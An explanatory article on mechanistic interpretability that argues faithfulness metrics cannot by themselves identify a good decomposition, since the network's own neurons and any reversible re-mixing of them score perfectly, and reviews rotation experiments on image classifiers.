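# The identity decomposition and why faithfulness alone cannot define a good decomposition

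## What a decomposition is and how its faithfulness is measured

A decomposition of a neural network expresses its activations or weights as a combination of components that people can study one at a time. It is the first step in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a trained network computes its answers. Researchers commonly judge a decomposition by its faithfulness, which is how closely the recombined components reproduce the original activations or weights. But faithfulness alone cannot identify a good decomposition. The identity decomposition, which takes the network's existing neurons as the components, reproduces the network exactly, whether or not anyone can say what a single neuron does.

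### Activations, weights and neurons

A network is a chain of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list for the next layer. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, write this step as h′ = f(h), where the chain starts with the input and ends with a probability for each possible output. The numbers in the lists are the activations, and they change with the input. The weights are the numbers inside the functions f, which training adjusts and which stay fixed afterwards. A typical layer multiplies the incoming list by a matrix of weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry of the result separately. The best-known such function, ReLU, turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A neuron is one entry of the list after that function has acted on it.

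Language models use a slightly more complicated layout, the transformer. For each token of text (a word or a piece of one), a transformer carries a vector called the residual stream from layer to layer. In each layer, an attention block moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each token separately. Both blocks read the residual stream and add their output to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the new residual stream as r + a + m, where r is the old vector, a is the attention output and m is the MLP output. Inside the MLP, one matrix expands the vector into a longer list of hidden units, a nonlinearity acts on that list, and a second matrix shrinks the list back to the width of the residual stream. The hidden units are the transformer's neurons. For example, a small model that Bushnaq,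 Braun and colleagues (2026) trained for their experiments in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* has four layers, a residual stream of 768 numbers, 3,072 neurons in each MLP and about 67 million weights. Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, has 239,616 neurons, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

A single entry of the residual stream looks much like a neuron, but no nonlinearity acts on it individually. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain why this matters using word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a model's input. If every embedding is multiplied by an invertible matrix M, and the weights that come next are multiplied by the inverse of M, the model behaves exactly as before, although every coordinate now means something else. The architecture therefore doesn't favor any one set of coordinates for the embeddings.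 An activation function breaks this symmetry because it treats each hidden unit separately, and Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates that the architecture privileges in this way. However, Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* confirms that the residual-stream coordinates of trained transformers do have some special significance, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales its adjustments separately for each dimension.

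Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons between neurons and learned components used the MLP's output as the neuron baseline. That output is a vector in the coordinates of the residual stream, taken after the second matrix has mixed the hidden units together, so a poor result for its coordinates is weak evidence against the neurons themselves.

### Why researchers look for parts, and why many stopped using neurons

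Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* explains that researchers know exactly what simple calculation each neuron performs, but cannot tell why those calculations together produce the network's behaviour. Studying a large network as a whole is hopeless because the space of its possible internal states grows exponentially with its size. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, see no way to search that space unless it splits into components that a person can understand independently. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the work to reverse engineering an engine, in which researchers take it apart, form hypotheses about what each part does, and then test them. If they divide the network into the wrong parts, the hypotheses and tests that follow will suffer too.

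Researchers hope to use decompositions to monitor a model for signs of dangerous reasoning, edit its weights with predictable results and forecast what it will do in situations nobody has tried. Full decomposition was long the main aim of Anthropic's interpretability team, but Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team shifted substantially towards safety work that could be useful immediately or within eighteen months.

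Neurons were the obvious first candidates for the parts, but many turned out to be polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. In Inception v1, an image classifier, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An observer who sees that neuron fire learns little about the input, and switching it off might disturb any of four abilities. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) lists two other observations that drove people away from neurons. Representations seemed to change from one layer to the next, and recalling a single fact seemed to involve many neurons at once.

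The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons has been the superposition hypothesis. A feature here is roughly a property of the input that the network represents, and the hypothesis is that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. A space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature makes others look slightly active too, which is called interference. If each feature is absent most of the time, interference is rare and a nonlinearity can filter out much of it. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a toy network that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the rest, but when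 they were rare, it began to store more than two. If real networks do the same, a single neuron takes part in many features and has no single meaning. The hypothesis has critics, including Cammarata, who attributes the classic polysemantic neurons mostly to ordinary faults of architecture and tooling in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*.

Superposition implies that there should be more components than neurons, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding them. It approximates an activation vector x as b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where b is a fixed offset, each d is a direction from a learned dictionary, and each f measures how strongly that direction is present on this input. An SAE is a small network with two halves. The encoder computes the strengths from x by a matrix multiplication and a ReLU, and the decoder adds the directions, weighted by those strengths, to b to give the reconstruction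 x̂. The SAE is trained to reconstruct x well while using few directions at a time. The average number of directions in use on one input is its L0. Bricken and colleagues applied SAEs to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and learned dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions, but focused mostly on one with 4,096.

### Measures of faithfulness

The most direct check on an SAE compares x with x̂. The reconstruction error is the squared distance between them, ‖x − x̂‖², averaged over many inputs. Since its size depends on how large the activations happen to be, researchers often convert it into the share of variance explained, for which *SynthSAEBench* (2026) gives the formula

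R² = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (total variance of x).

R² is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that always returns the average activation. It weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it, which may differ from how much the rest of the network depends on that direction. Replacing the activations with a reconstruction whose R² is 0.95 could therefore reduce the network's performance slightly or seriously.

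To find out which, researchers splice the reconstruction into the running model. They stop the computation at the chosen layer, replace x with x̂, let the later layers carry on and see how much worse the model now predicts the next token. The yardstick is the model's cross-entropy loss, which is lower when the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines the loss recovered as

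1 − (loss with x̂ − original loss) / (loss with x set to zero − original loss),

and the version of Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, is the same formula rearranged. An SAE that always outputs zeros recovers 0%. The 100% mark belongs to the identity function, which hands x on untouched.

A high percentage of loss recovered can hide a large increase in loss. Setting a whole layer's activations to zero usually raises the loss so much that most reconstructions score well by comparison. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 8.0 with the layer zeroed and to 3.2 with the reconstruction. The loss recovered is 96%, but a rise of 0.2 is a lot for a language model. Bushnaq and colleagues make such differences easier to judge by finding how much of its training compute the original model had used when it had the same loss. Their small transformer has a loss of 2.71. One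 version of their decomposition has a loss of 2.84, which the original had already reached with 27% of its training compute; even a loss of 2.72 corresponds to only 82%. According to Sharkey and colleagues, splicing an SAE with 16 million dictionary entries into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

It also matters what the experimenters spliced into the model. The circuit experiments in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* add an error term e = x − x̂ back to the SAE's output x̂, so the sum equals x whatever the dictionary contains. This preserves the model's behaviour, but the sum is exact only because of the error term, and Sharkey and colleagues object that this term holds everything the dictionary failed to explain.

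Other methods divide the weights instead of the activations, so faithfulness means something different for them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, require the components to add up to the network's original weights. They measure any mismatch as the mean squared error between θ and P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C, where θ is all the weights and each P is one component. This is stricter than requiring the same behaviour, which identical weights guarantee but different weights can also produce. Here too, a remainder can make the match exact. Bushnaq and colleagues define one extra component for each matrix as whatever the others leave over, and train it to be small and dispensable.

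Components can add up to the correct sum without doing separate jobs, so Bushnaq and colleagues add a requirement that they call mechanistic faithfulness. For every input, their method estimates which components the network needs. Switching off the others, wholly or partly and in any combination, should then leave the output unchanged. This is demanding because two components might cancel each other's effects on the output. Removing both would do no harm but removing only one would, so the method has to count both as needed. Testing every combination would take far too long, so the researchers had an optimiser search for the most damaging one. They measured the damage by the KL divergence, which is zero when the altered model gives the same output probabilities as the original and grows as the two diverge. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of search and 25.3 after 160. With all its components switched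 on, the same decomposition had a loss within 0.01 of the original's, so a decomposition can closely match the original model on that measure and still do badly under this search. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt, however, that complete robustness is even desirable.

That test already belongs to a wider family, which judges a decomposition by whether predictions about it hold up when someone interferes with the network. Researchers who study circuits pick out a small set of components that supposedly carries out one task, and fix every other component at its average value. Arora and colleagues, following earlier work, used sentences that begin with phrases such as "The parents" and recorded the model's preference for "are" over "is". The faithfulness of the circuit is

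(preference with only the circuit intact − preference with everything fixed) / (preference of the whole model − preference with everything fixed),

so that a circuit which keeps the whole preference scores 1. The score concerns that one task and carries no information about the rest of what the model does.

Interchange interventions test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Sutter and colleagues use a task with four inputs in which the answer is "true" if the first pair and the second pair are both equal or both unequal. One candidate algorithm works out the two equalities separately and then compares them. If a base input has an unequal first pair and an equal second pair, the right answer is "false". The experimenter runs a second input whose first pair is equal, then copies the activations that supposedly hold the first pair's result from that run into the base run. If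 the network works as the algorithm does, its answer should flip to "true". Interchange intervention accuracy, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines formally, is the proportion of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. When the copied activations come from the base input itself, the measure reduces to ordinary accuracy. The swaps can reveal a mismatch that ordinary accuracy misses. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes a network that gets every answer right but departs from the proposed algorithm under intervention. The result depends on where the experimenter looks for the algorithm's variables, which may be in particular neurons or in a transformation of their activations.

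All these measures compare a decomposition with the original network, so the original network itself scores perfectly. Braun and colleagues observe that a neuron-by-neuron description accounts for a network's behaviour with perfect accuracy, but they object that it is needlessly long and made of polysemantic pieces. Brevity and clarity are separate requirements from accuracy and may compete with it. Bushnaq and colleagues regard a trade-off between the number of parts in use and the quality of the reconstruction as fundamental to any decomposition. The remaining questions are what we must add to faithfulness so that a high score means the components are good, and whether adding it must make the decomposition less faithful.

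## Why the neurons and every reversible re-mixing of them score perfectly

Infinitely many decompositions reproduce a network without error. The network's own neurons are one, and any reversible re-mixing of them is another. The proof takes a few lines of algebra.

### The argument, with two neurons

Let h be the list of a layer's n activations after the nonlinearity, and let W be the weight matrix that the next layer applies to h. Let A be any invertible n × n matrix, and let z = Ah be the new activations. We can recover the original activations because A⁻¹z = A⁻¹Ah = h. If we also replace W with WA⁻¹, the next layer computes WA⁻¹z = WA⁻¹Ah = Wh, as it did before, so all later activations and the network's output stay the same.

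This is a decomposition in the ordinary sense. The entries of z are the strengths of the components, the columns of A⁻¹ are their directions, and h is the sum of the directions weighted by the strengths. The identity decomposition is the case A = I, where each direction is a single neuron. Nearly every square matrix is invertible, so a researcher could fill A with random numbers and get a perfectly faithful decomposition whose components are almost certainly gibberish.

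For example, suppose a layer of two neurons with activations h = (2, 0) feeds a single unit with weights (1, 3). The unit receives 2 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2. If A turns the axes by 45 degrees and flips one of them, the new components are (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and (h₁ − h₂)/√2. The flip makes A its own inverse. The activations become (√2, √2) and the weights become (2√2, −√2), so the unit receives 4 − 2 = 2, as before.

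On this input the neurons look tidier, because the rotation turned one active component into two. But on h = (1, 1) the rotation turns two active components into one, giving new activations of (√2, 0), and the unit receives 4 in either description. Which description is sparser therefore depends on the inputs the network usually receives. Both descriptions are perfectly faithful on both inputs, so we can't use faithfulness to choose between them.

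The weights can be split in just as many ways. With one piece per neuron, the weights (1, 3) are the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 3). With one piece per rotated component, they are the sum of (2, 2) and (−1, 1). For any invertible A, multiplying each column of WA⁻¹ by the matching row of A and adding the results gives W. Requiring the components to sum to the original weights therefore doesn't exclude any of these splits.

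A reversible re-mixing scores perfectly only if it is applied after one nonlinearity and undone before the next. Rotating a ReLU's inputs changes its outputs, and *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) reports that random rotations at that point do serious harm.

### Rotating a whole language model

Researchers have applied the same algebra to the residual stream of entire language models. The normalisation steps between blocks restrict A to orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths and angles, as rotations do. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a short derivation for a block that computes F(x) = W_out σ(W_in x), where σ is the nonlinearity. An orthogonal matrix Q changes the incoming vector to Qx, and the weights W_in and W_out are replaced by W_in Qᵀ and QW_out. Since QᵀQ = I, Q cancels before the nonlinearity,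 which still receives W_in x. The block then outputs QF(x), the old output in the new coordinates, which the next block takes as input.

LayerNorm, a common kind of normalisation, interferes with re-mixing. It subtracts the average of all the coordinates, so it treats the direction in which all coordinates are equal differently from the others. SliceGPT, an earlier method, avoids this problem by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring weight matrices.

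*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves that a rotated model gives the same outputs as the original on every input. The paper is about testing whether two models have a common origin, and rotation is a concern because someone could use it to disguise a copied model. Rotation also has an engineering use. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates language models to remove outlying activation values, so that the models can run on four-bit numbers.

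Anthropic tested the invariance on a transformer with 200 million parameters, after swapping LayerNorm for a version that has no preferred direction. The researchers generated a random rotation and multiplied it, or its inverse, into every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. The rotation changed the model's loss of about 3.02 nats by a tiny amount, much less than training from a different random seed would.

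The individual coordinates, however, changed greatly. The researchers' standard model had a residual stream of 1,280 numbers, and in a typical layer 20 to 60 of these coordinates sometimes took extreme values. After a random rotation, the values looked like draws from a bell curve. Someone studying single coordinates would have described the two models very differently even though they behave alike, and no test of behaviour would have shown which description was better.

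### Why a longer dictionary does not help

The decompositions so far have had as many components as dimensions. A sparse autoencoder usually has more, and the extra components add trivial solutions rather than ruling them out.

Each coordinate hᵢ gets two dictionary entries, one pointing along its axis and the other in the opposite direction. The encoder computes ReLU(hᵢ) as the strength of the first and ReLU(−hᵢ) as the strength of the second. Any number satisfies hᵢ = ReLU(hᵢ) − ReLU(−hᵢ), because at least one of the terms is zero and the other is |hᵢ|. For h = (3, −1), the four strengths are 3, 0, 0 and 1, and the reconstruction is 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, −1) = (3, −1). An autoencoder with 2d entries can therefore copy any d-dimensional activation exactly. The same construction can copy Ah exactly for any invertible matrix A.

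Bricken and colleagues examined a dictionary of 4,096 entries that described only 512 neurons. A perfect copy of the neurons would have needed at most 1,024 entries, and the other 3,072 could have gone unused. Those spare entries also allow many more perfect dictionaries, because they can duplicate directions already in use, with each direction's strength divided between its copies in any proportion.

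An autoencoder trained only on reconstruction error can't improve on a coordinate-by-coordinate copy of its input, because the copy already has zero error. The copy uses one entry for every nonzero coordinate, which may be most of them, but reconstruction error doesn't penalize this lack of sparsity.

### What the other measures reward

The identity decomposition reaches the best possible value on every measure of closeness that researchers commonly use.

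| Measure | Score of the identity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 | The reconstruction is the original activation |
| Variance explained (R²) | 1 | There is no error to subtract |
| Loss recovered | 100% | The later layers receive the same vector |
| Training compute recovered | 100% | The loss is the original model's loss |
| Mismatch of summed weights | 0 | The pieces add up to the original weights |
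| KL divergence under hostile ablation | 0 | If every component counts as needed, none is left to switch off |
| Circuit faithfulness (ratio) | 1 | The circuit is the whole model |
| Interchange intervention accuracy | 100% | The proposed algorithm is the network itself |

The results of Bushnaq and colleagues include the untouched model, with 100% of training compute recovered. Even their search for the most damaging ablation has a trivial solution. They point out that one could call the whole model a single component without having decomposed anything. So trivial solutions exist at both extremes, with the whole network as one component and with every neuron as its own.

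A perfect score for interchange intervention accuracy is guaranteed when the proposed algorithm is the network itself, neuron by neuron. A simpler algorithm has no such guarantee, although Sutter and colleagues show that it can score well far too easily if the experimenter allows unrestricted nonlinear re-mixings.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) explains why measures that look so different share this weakness. It puts circuit faithfulness and interchange intervention accuracy into one form. The experimenter asks a set of questions about the network, such as what it would output if a certain activation took a certain value. The explanation predicts the answers, and the score is the average discrepancy between those predictions and what the network does. If the explanation is the network itself, the discrepancy is zero. It is also zero for a re-mixed copy, because we can compute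 the value of z that matches any value forced on h. Harder questions can therefore rule out other explanations, but not the network or its re-mixed copies.

The identity does not, however, maximise raw performance. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) studies how language models learn a task from examples in the prompt, and finds a circuit of 189 attention heads that does the task better than the intact model, presumably because some of the heads outside the circuit interfere. This circuit would beat the identity on a measure of performance alone. But outperforming the model makes the circuit a less accurate description of it, so a measure of closeness should score the circuit lower. The same paper calls its exact decomposition of the model an accounting identity, which "does not test faithfulness".

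### The whole network as a circuit

Research on circuits addressed this problem early and explicitly. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the part of GPT-2 small that identifies who receives something. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then says "John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Their circuit uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. They write F for the average difference between the logits of the right and wrong names, where logits are the raw scores from which the model computes its probabilities. For the whole model M, F was 3.56. To compute F for the circuit C, they replaced the output of each head outside C with its average output on similar sentences with unrelated names.

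Faithfulness is then measured by the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, where smaller is better. The circuit's gap was 0.46, or 13% of the model's score. If C is the whole network, the gap is zero.

Wang and colleagues had another reason to distrust the measure. When they knocked out the heads that copy the right name to the output, other heads took over, and the score fell by only 5%. A circuit without those backup heads can score as faithful even though it leaves out something the model would use. A naive version of the circuit, which left out the backup heads and some heads that make the right answer less likely, had a gap of just 0.1, so it did better on faithfulness than the fuller circuit.

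So they added a second criterion, completeness. If any set K of heads is removed from both the circuit and the model, the two should still perform alike, so |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every K. The naive circuit failed this test when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. Even the better circuit did badly on one K found by a targeted search, where the discrepancy was 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. But the whole network always satisfies completeness, because if C = M, the two terms are equal for every K.

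Only their third criterion, minimality, can rule out the whole network. It requires that for every head v in the circuit, there is some set K such that removing v in addition to K noticeably changes the score. Every head in the published circuit passed, with an effect of at least 1% of the original score. The whole network fails if it contains even one head that plays no part in the task. Wang and colleagues say they introduced minimality because a circuit can be faithful and complete and still contain unnecessary parts.

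*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of how the criteria conflict. An input X is 0 or 1. Two nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. There are four possible circuits: neither node, A alone, B alone, or both. The empty circuit is wrong whenever X is 1, and the other three make no errors. A alone and B alone tie for the smallest faithful circuit, and no rule that treats both nodes the same can choose between them, because swapping the nodes leaves the model unchanged.

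If we test more thoroughly and force A to 1, the model outputs 1 for every input. The circuit with only B predicts that the output equals X, which is wrong when X is 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. Only the whole network passes both tests. That is the right answer in a model this small, since both nodes are in use. For a large model it is discouraging, because making a faithfulness test stricter moves the best-scoring circuit towards the identity.

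### Why a score at a fixed size is informative

Published circuit scores are still informative because researchers rarely let a circuit grow without limit. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) notes that circuits often contain less than 5% of a model's edges, the connections between its attention heads and MLPs. A faithfulness test of such a circuit corrupts more than 95% of the connections, so it is hard for the circuit to still produce the right name. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports faithfulness at exactly 5% of edges and plots how it changes as the circuit grows. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) similarly plots each method's faithfulness as the cut-off for including a component varies.

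In each case, the size limit excludes the identity, which needs 100% of the edges. A faithfulness score of 0.9 with 5% of the edges is informative because most sets of that size would score badly. Without the size, the same score could describe a small, informative set of edges or a model with a few heads missing. What researchers call faithfulness results here therefore depend on both faithfulness and size.

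A limit on the number of objects also has to account for how much each object contains. Bushnaq and colleagues prefer the decomposition that captures the same performance with fewer objects, but only if the objects contain similar amounts of computational machinery. Otherwise, the whole network counted as one object would always be preferred.

### Earlier statements of the point

This observation predates mechanistic interpretability's interest in circuits and dictionaries. In *A Survey of Inductive Biases for Factorial Representation-Learning*, Ridgeway (2016) discusses how to encode data such as photographs of faces. He notes that leaving the input untransformed gives a perfectly faithful representation, and argues that a good representation must therefore also be compact. He also raises the problem of re-mixing, using principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for summarising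 data by a few uncorrelated directions. PCA solutions are unique only up to rotation, which Ridgeway regards as an obstacle to interpretation because it is hard to attach a meaning to one solution when another is equally valid.

Braun and colleagues applied this point to the weights of neural networks in 2025. They objected that a neuron-by-neuron description, though accurate, doesn't divide the network into its natural parts, so they look for components that are few and simple as well as faithful.

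Two papers from 2026 base formal definitions on the premise that faithfulness alone is not enough. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) use the term "identity refinement" for the early practice of treating neurons as the units of analysis. They argue that any measure of faithfulness must be balanced by a measure of complexity, and they propose looking for the least complex explanation whose faithfulness stays above a chosen threshold. In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) observe that fidelity by itself admits "degenerate identity-like decompositions". Their definition also requires the components to differ from one another and each to be clearly smaller than the original model. The size requirement excludes a component that is a copy of the model, but it would not exclude the neurons,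 since each neuron is tiny.

### What the argument does and does not establish

If faithfulness is the only criterion, the neurons, a random re-mixing of them and an autoencoder that copies its input all get a perfect score. Methods that only approximate the activations score lower. For example, a dictionary that explains 95% of the variance ranks below the random re-mixing, which explains all of it, even if every direction in the dictionary has a clear meaning. To prefer the dictionary, we need another criterion, such as how few components it uses at a time.

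The neurons may still be good components, but their perfect score is not evidence either way. The architecture gives some reason to think they are good, since it singles out their axes. In the two-neuron example, if most inputs resemble (2, 0), the neurons give the sparser description, and we should prefer them for that reason.

Researchers also can't drop faithfulness and rely on the second criterion alone, because that criterion has trivial solutions too. The empty circuit, for example, is the smallest possible but explains nothing. Similarly, Lee and colleagues note that their rule that components must differ would, on its own, accept divisions that get the model's behaviour wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls faithfulness the non-negotiable requirement, although it grants that a faithful circuit can be too large to understand. A dictionary can be sparse and have appealing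 labels even if its entries play no part in producing the behaviour they seem to describe. Bushnaq and colleagues treat good reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient. In their view, if the selected components fail to reproduce what the model does, the decomposition has either missed some of the model's mechanisms or picked out spurious ones.

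## Rotating the neurons of an image classifier

Since the neurons and their re-mixed copies get the same faithfulness score, we could choose between them by asking whether a person can tell what each component responds to. Researchers first tested this idea on image classifiers, in experiments that changed the basis but kept the network's behaviour fixed. The main results date from 2013 to 2022 and are now mostly of historical interest. Researchers have since moved on to language models, where they still use random directions as a baseline but have other models describe what each component responds to.

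### Judging directions by their top images

Researchers used to interpret a unit by collecting the images that activated it most and looking for what they had in common. These are the images x with the largest dot product φ(x)·eᵢ, where φ(x) is the list of the layer's activations on x and eᵢ is the axis of unit i. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues did the same with random directions v, ranking images by φ(x)·v. They used a small network that classifies handwritten digits and AlexNet, an early deep image classifier.

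In both networks, the images that most activated a single unit looked alike, and so did the images with the highest activation along a random direction. For example, the top images for one unit were digits with a round lower stroke, and those for one random direction were digits with a loop at the lower left. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the neurons are no better than a random basis for inspecting a layer, and that the meaning lies in the whole space of activations.

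If they were right, adding human interpretability as a constraint would be useless, because a random rotation would satisfy it as well as the neurons do. But their evidence was a few rows of pictures, which they judged by eye without counting how many units or directions looked coherent. They also acknowledged that the images that activate a unit most don't explain how it behaves on other inputs.

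### Counting concept detectors

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgment with a count. They assembled Broden, a collection of images labelled, mostly pixel by pixel, with 1,197 concepts, which include colours, textures, materials, objects, parts of objects and scenes. A unit in a convolutional layer repeats the same calculation at every position in an image, so its output is a coarse map. To test whether a unit detects lamps, the method finds the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection. It then enlarges each map to the size of its image, marks the pixels above the threshold and compares them with the pixels labelled "lamp". The score is the intersection over union,

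IoU = (pixels in both sets) / (pixels in at least one set),

where both counts run over all the images with labels of the relevant kind. If the unit marks 1,000 pixels, lamps cover 1,500 and 500 pixels are in both sets, the IoU is 500/2,000 = 0.25. A unit counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04. This is lenient, but Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the counts without changing how networks rank. A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that its units detect.

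Bau and colleagues then rotated the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. The layer has 256 units, so they drew a random rotation Q of 256-dimensional space and scored the entries of Qf(x), where f(x) is the layer's original output. The network classifies every image as before if the rotation is undone before the next layer, but the rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. They also tried partial rotations Q^α, where α = 0 leaves the axes in place and α = 1 gives the full rotation. The number of detectors fell as the rotation grew.

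In a longer paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the count fell in both. They also froze the lower layers of a network and retrained the upper layers from scratch. Accuracy was 51.9% with the original activations as input and 51.7% with rotated ones. The rotated coordinates are therefore about as easy for a network to learn from as the original ones, even though far fewer of them match a concept.

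Training can also reduce the number of detectors without deliberate rotation. Bau and colleagues trained an AlexNet with batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's activations. It was slightly more accurate than the ordinary version (50.5% against 50.0%) but had significantly fewer detectors. They suspect that batch normalisation lets the axes rotate easily during training.

### Why the two studies disagree

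Szegedy and colleagues looked only at the images that activated a direction most. The IoU counts every pixel above the threshold in the whole collection, and it also falls when a unit misses labelled pixels. In Zhou and colleagues' rotated AlexNet, the top images of the best direction for detecting heads looked highly consistent, but the direction's IoU was lower than that of the best single unit. For most concepts, though, the top images also looked worse after rotation.

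The top-images test is also easy to pass, particularly with handwritten digits. There are only ten digits, so almost any direction in a layer trained to separate them will probably favour one or two. Szegedy and colleagues asked only whether the images had something in common, whereas Network Dissection requires a match with a concept on a list. A direction whose top images share some quality that Broden has no label for would pass the visual test but would not be counted by Network Dissection.

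The count is better evidence because it applies a fixed rule to many images. It shows that rotated directions match far fewer of the listed concepts, but it doesn't show that they have no meaning.

### What the ReLU singles out

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, trace the special status of the neurons to the activation function σ. For some matrices A, re-mixing the inputs to σ with A has the same effect as re-mixing its outputs with a matrix B, so that σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x. If σ leaves its input unchanged, every invertible A has such a B, with B = A. For ReLU, the only invertible matrices that have one are those that reorder the neurons, multiply each by a positive number, or do both.

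Reordering works because ReLU applies the same function to every entry, and positive rescaling works because, for example, ReLU(3x) = 3 ReLU(x). A negative factor fails because ReLU(−x) is not −ReLU(x). Rotations generally fail too, as the matrix A from the earlier two-neuron example shows. It turns (x₁, x₂) into ((x₁ + x₂)/√2, (x₁ − x₂)/√2). ReLU turns the inputs (1, 0) and (1, −1) into the same output, (1, 0), so Bσ(x) is the same for both inputs for any matrix B. But A turns them into roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1.41), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Therefore, no matrix B can make Bσ(x) equal σ(Ax) for both inputs.

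Godfrey and colleagues also prove that this set of matrices determines the neuron axes. If every matrix in the set maps a finite collection of rays onto itself, each ray must point along a neuron axis, in the positive or negative direction. The architecture therefore distinguishes the neuron axes from other directions even before training.

The re-mixings with perfect scores avoid this obstacle because no ReLU acts on the re-mixed components. Faithfulness doesn't measure this difference between them and the neurons.

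If the ReLU explains the result of Bau and colleagues, the neurons should lose their advantage without it. Godfrey and colleagues tested this on three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The first was a standard ResNet-50, whose blocks of layers each end in a ReLU. The second was a ResNet-50 trained without that final ReLU, and the third was a ConvNeXt, a newer design with no activation function at that point. Rotating the blocks' outputs lowered the share of interpretable units in the standard network, left it unchanged in the modified one and raised it in the ConvNeXt.

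This control supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The two networks without the final ReLU had far fewer concept detectors in any basis, so rotation had fewer to remove. Inside the blocks, the share of interpretable units tended to rise with rotation, which Godfrey and colleagues found surprising. Their theorem shows which axes are special to the ReLU, but it doesn't show that training will place human concepts along them.

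Later experiments fill part of that gap. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) uses activation functions whose special directions the experimenter can rotate away from the usual axes. According to *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), activations tended to align with the special directions and to move with them. The same paper lists normalisation, initialisation and optimisers among the other things that can single out directions.

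### Human interpretability as the added constraint

The rotation test shows that human interpretability can distinguish between two equally faithful descriptions. Interpretability is also close to what people want from a decomposition, and it doesn't automatically favour the neurons. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested 481 people on components of two image classifiers. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a component and nine contrasting images, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine. They did better with directions from a learned dictionary than with neurons, especially in deeper layers. Neurons may therefore be easier to interpret than randomly rotated directions but harder than well-chosen ones, although this dictionary, unlike a rotation, only approximates the activations.

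One objection is that the score depends on who or what supplies the labels. Bau and colleagues concede that a unit will score badly if it detects a concept missing from Broden. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled 123 neurons of a scene classifier twice, using two different parts of Broden, and 60 neurons received very different labels. One was labelled a pool-table detector with one set of images and a horse detector with the other. People also disagree with some of the automatic labels. For interpretable units in AlexNet's fifth layer, raters accepted 71% of the labels from Network Dissection and 91% of those written by people.

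This weakens individual labels more than it weakens the rotation test, which scores both bases against the same list of concepts. Gaps in the list could explain the 80% fall only if rotated directions matched the missing concepts much more often than neurons did.

Researchers can also test people directly instead of using a list, but such tests have problems too. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) reran an earlier version of the two-image task after replacing the strongly activating images with nearly uninformative ones. Participants should have been right half the time, but they were right 60% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, presumably because they could still rule out the wrong answer. Relative to these baselines, the transformer was more interpretable than the ResNet-50, although its raw score was lower.

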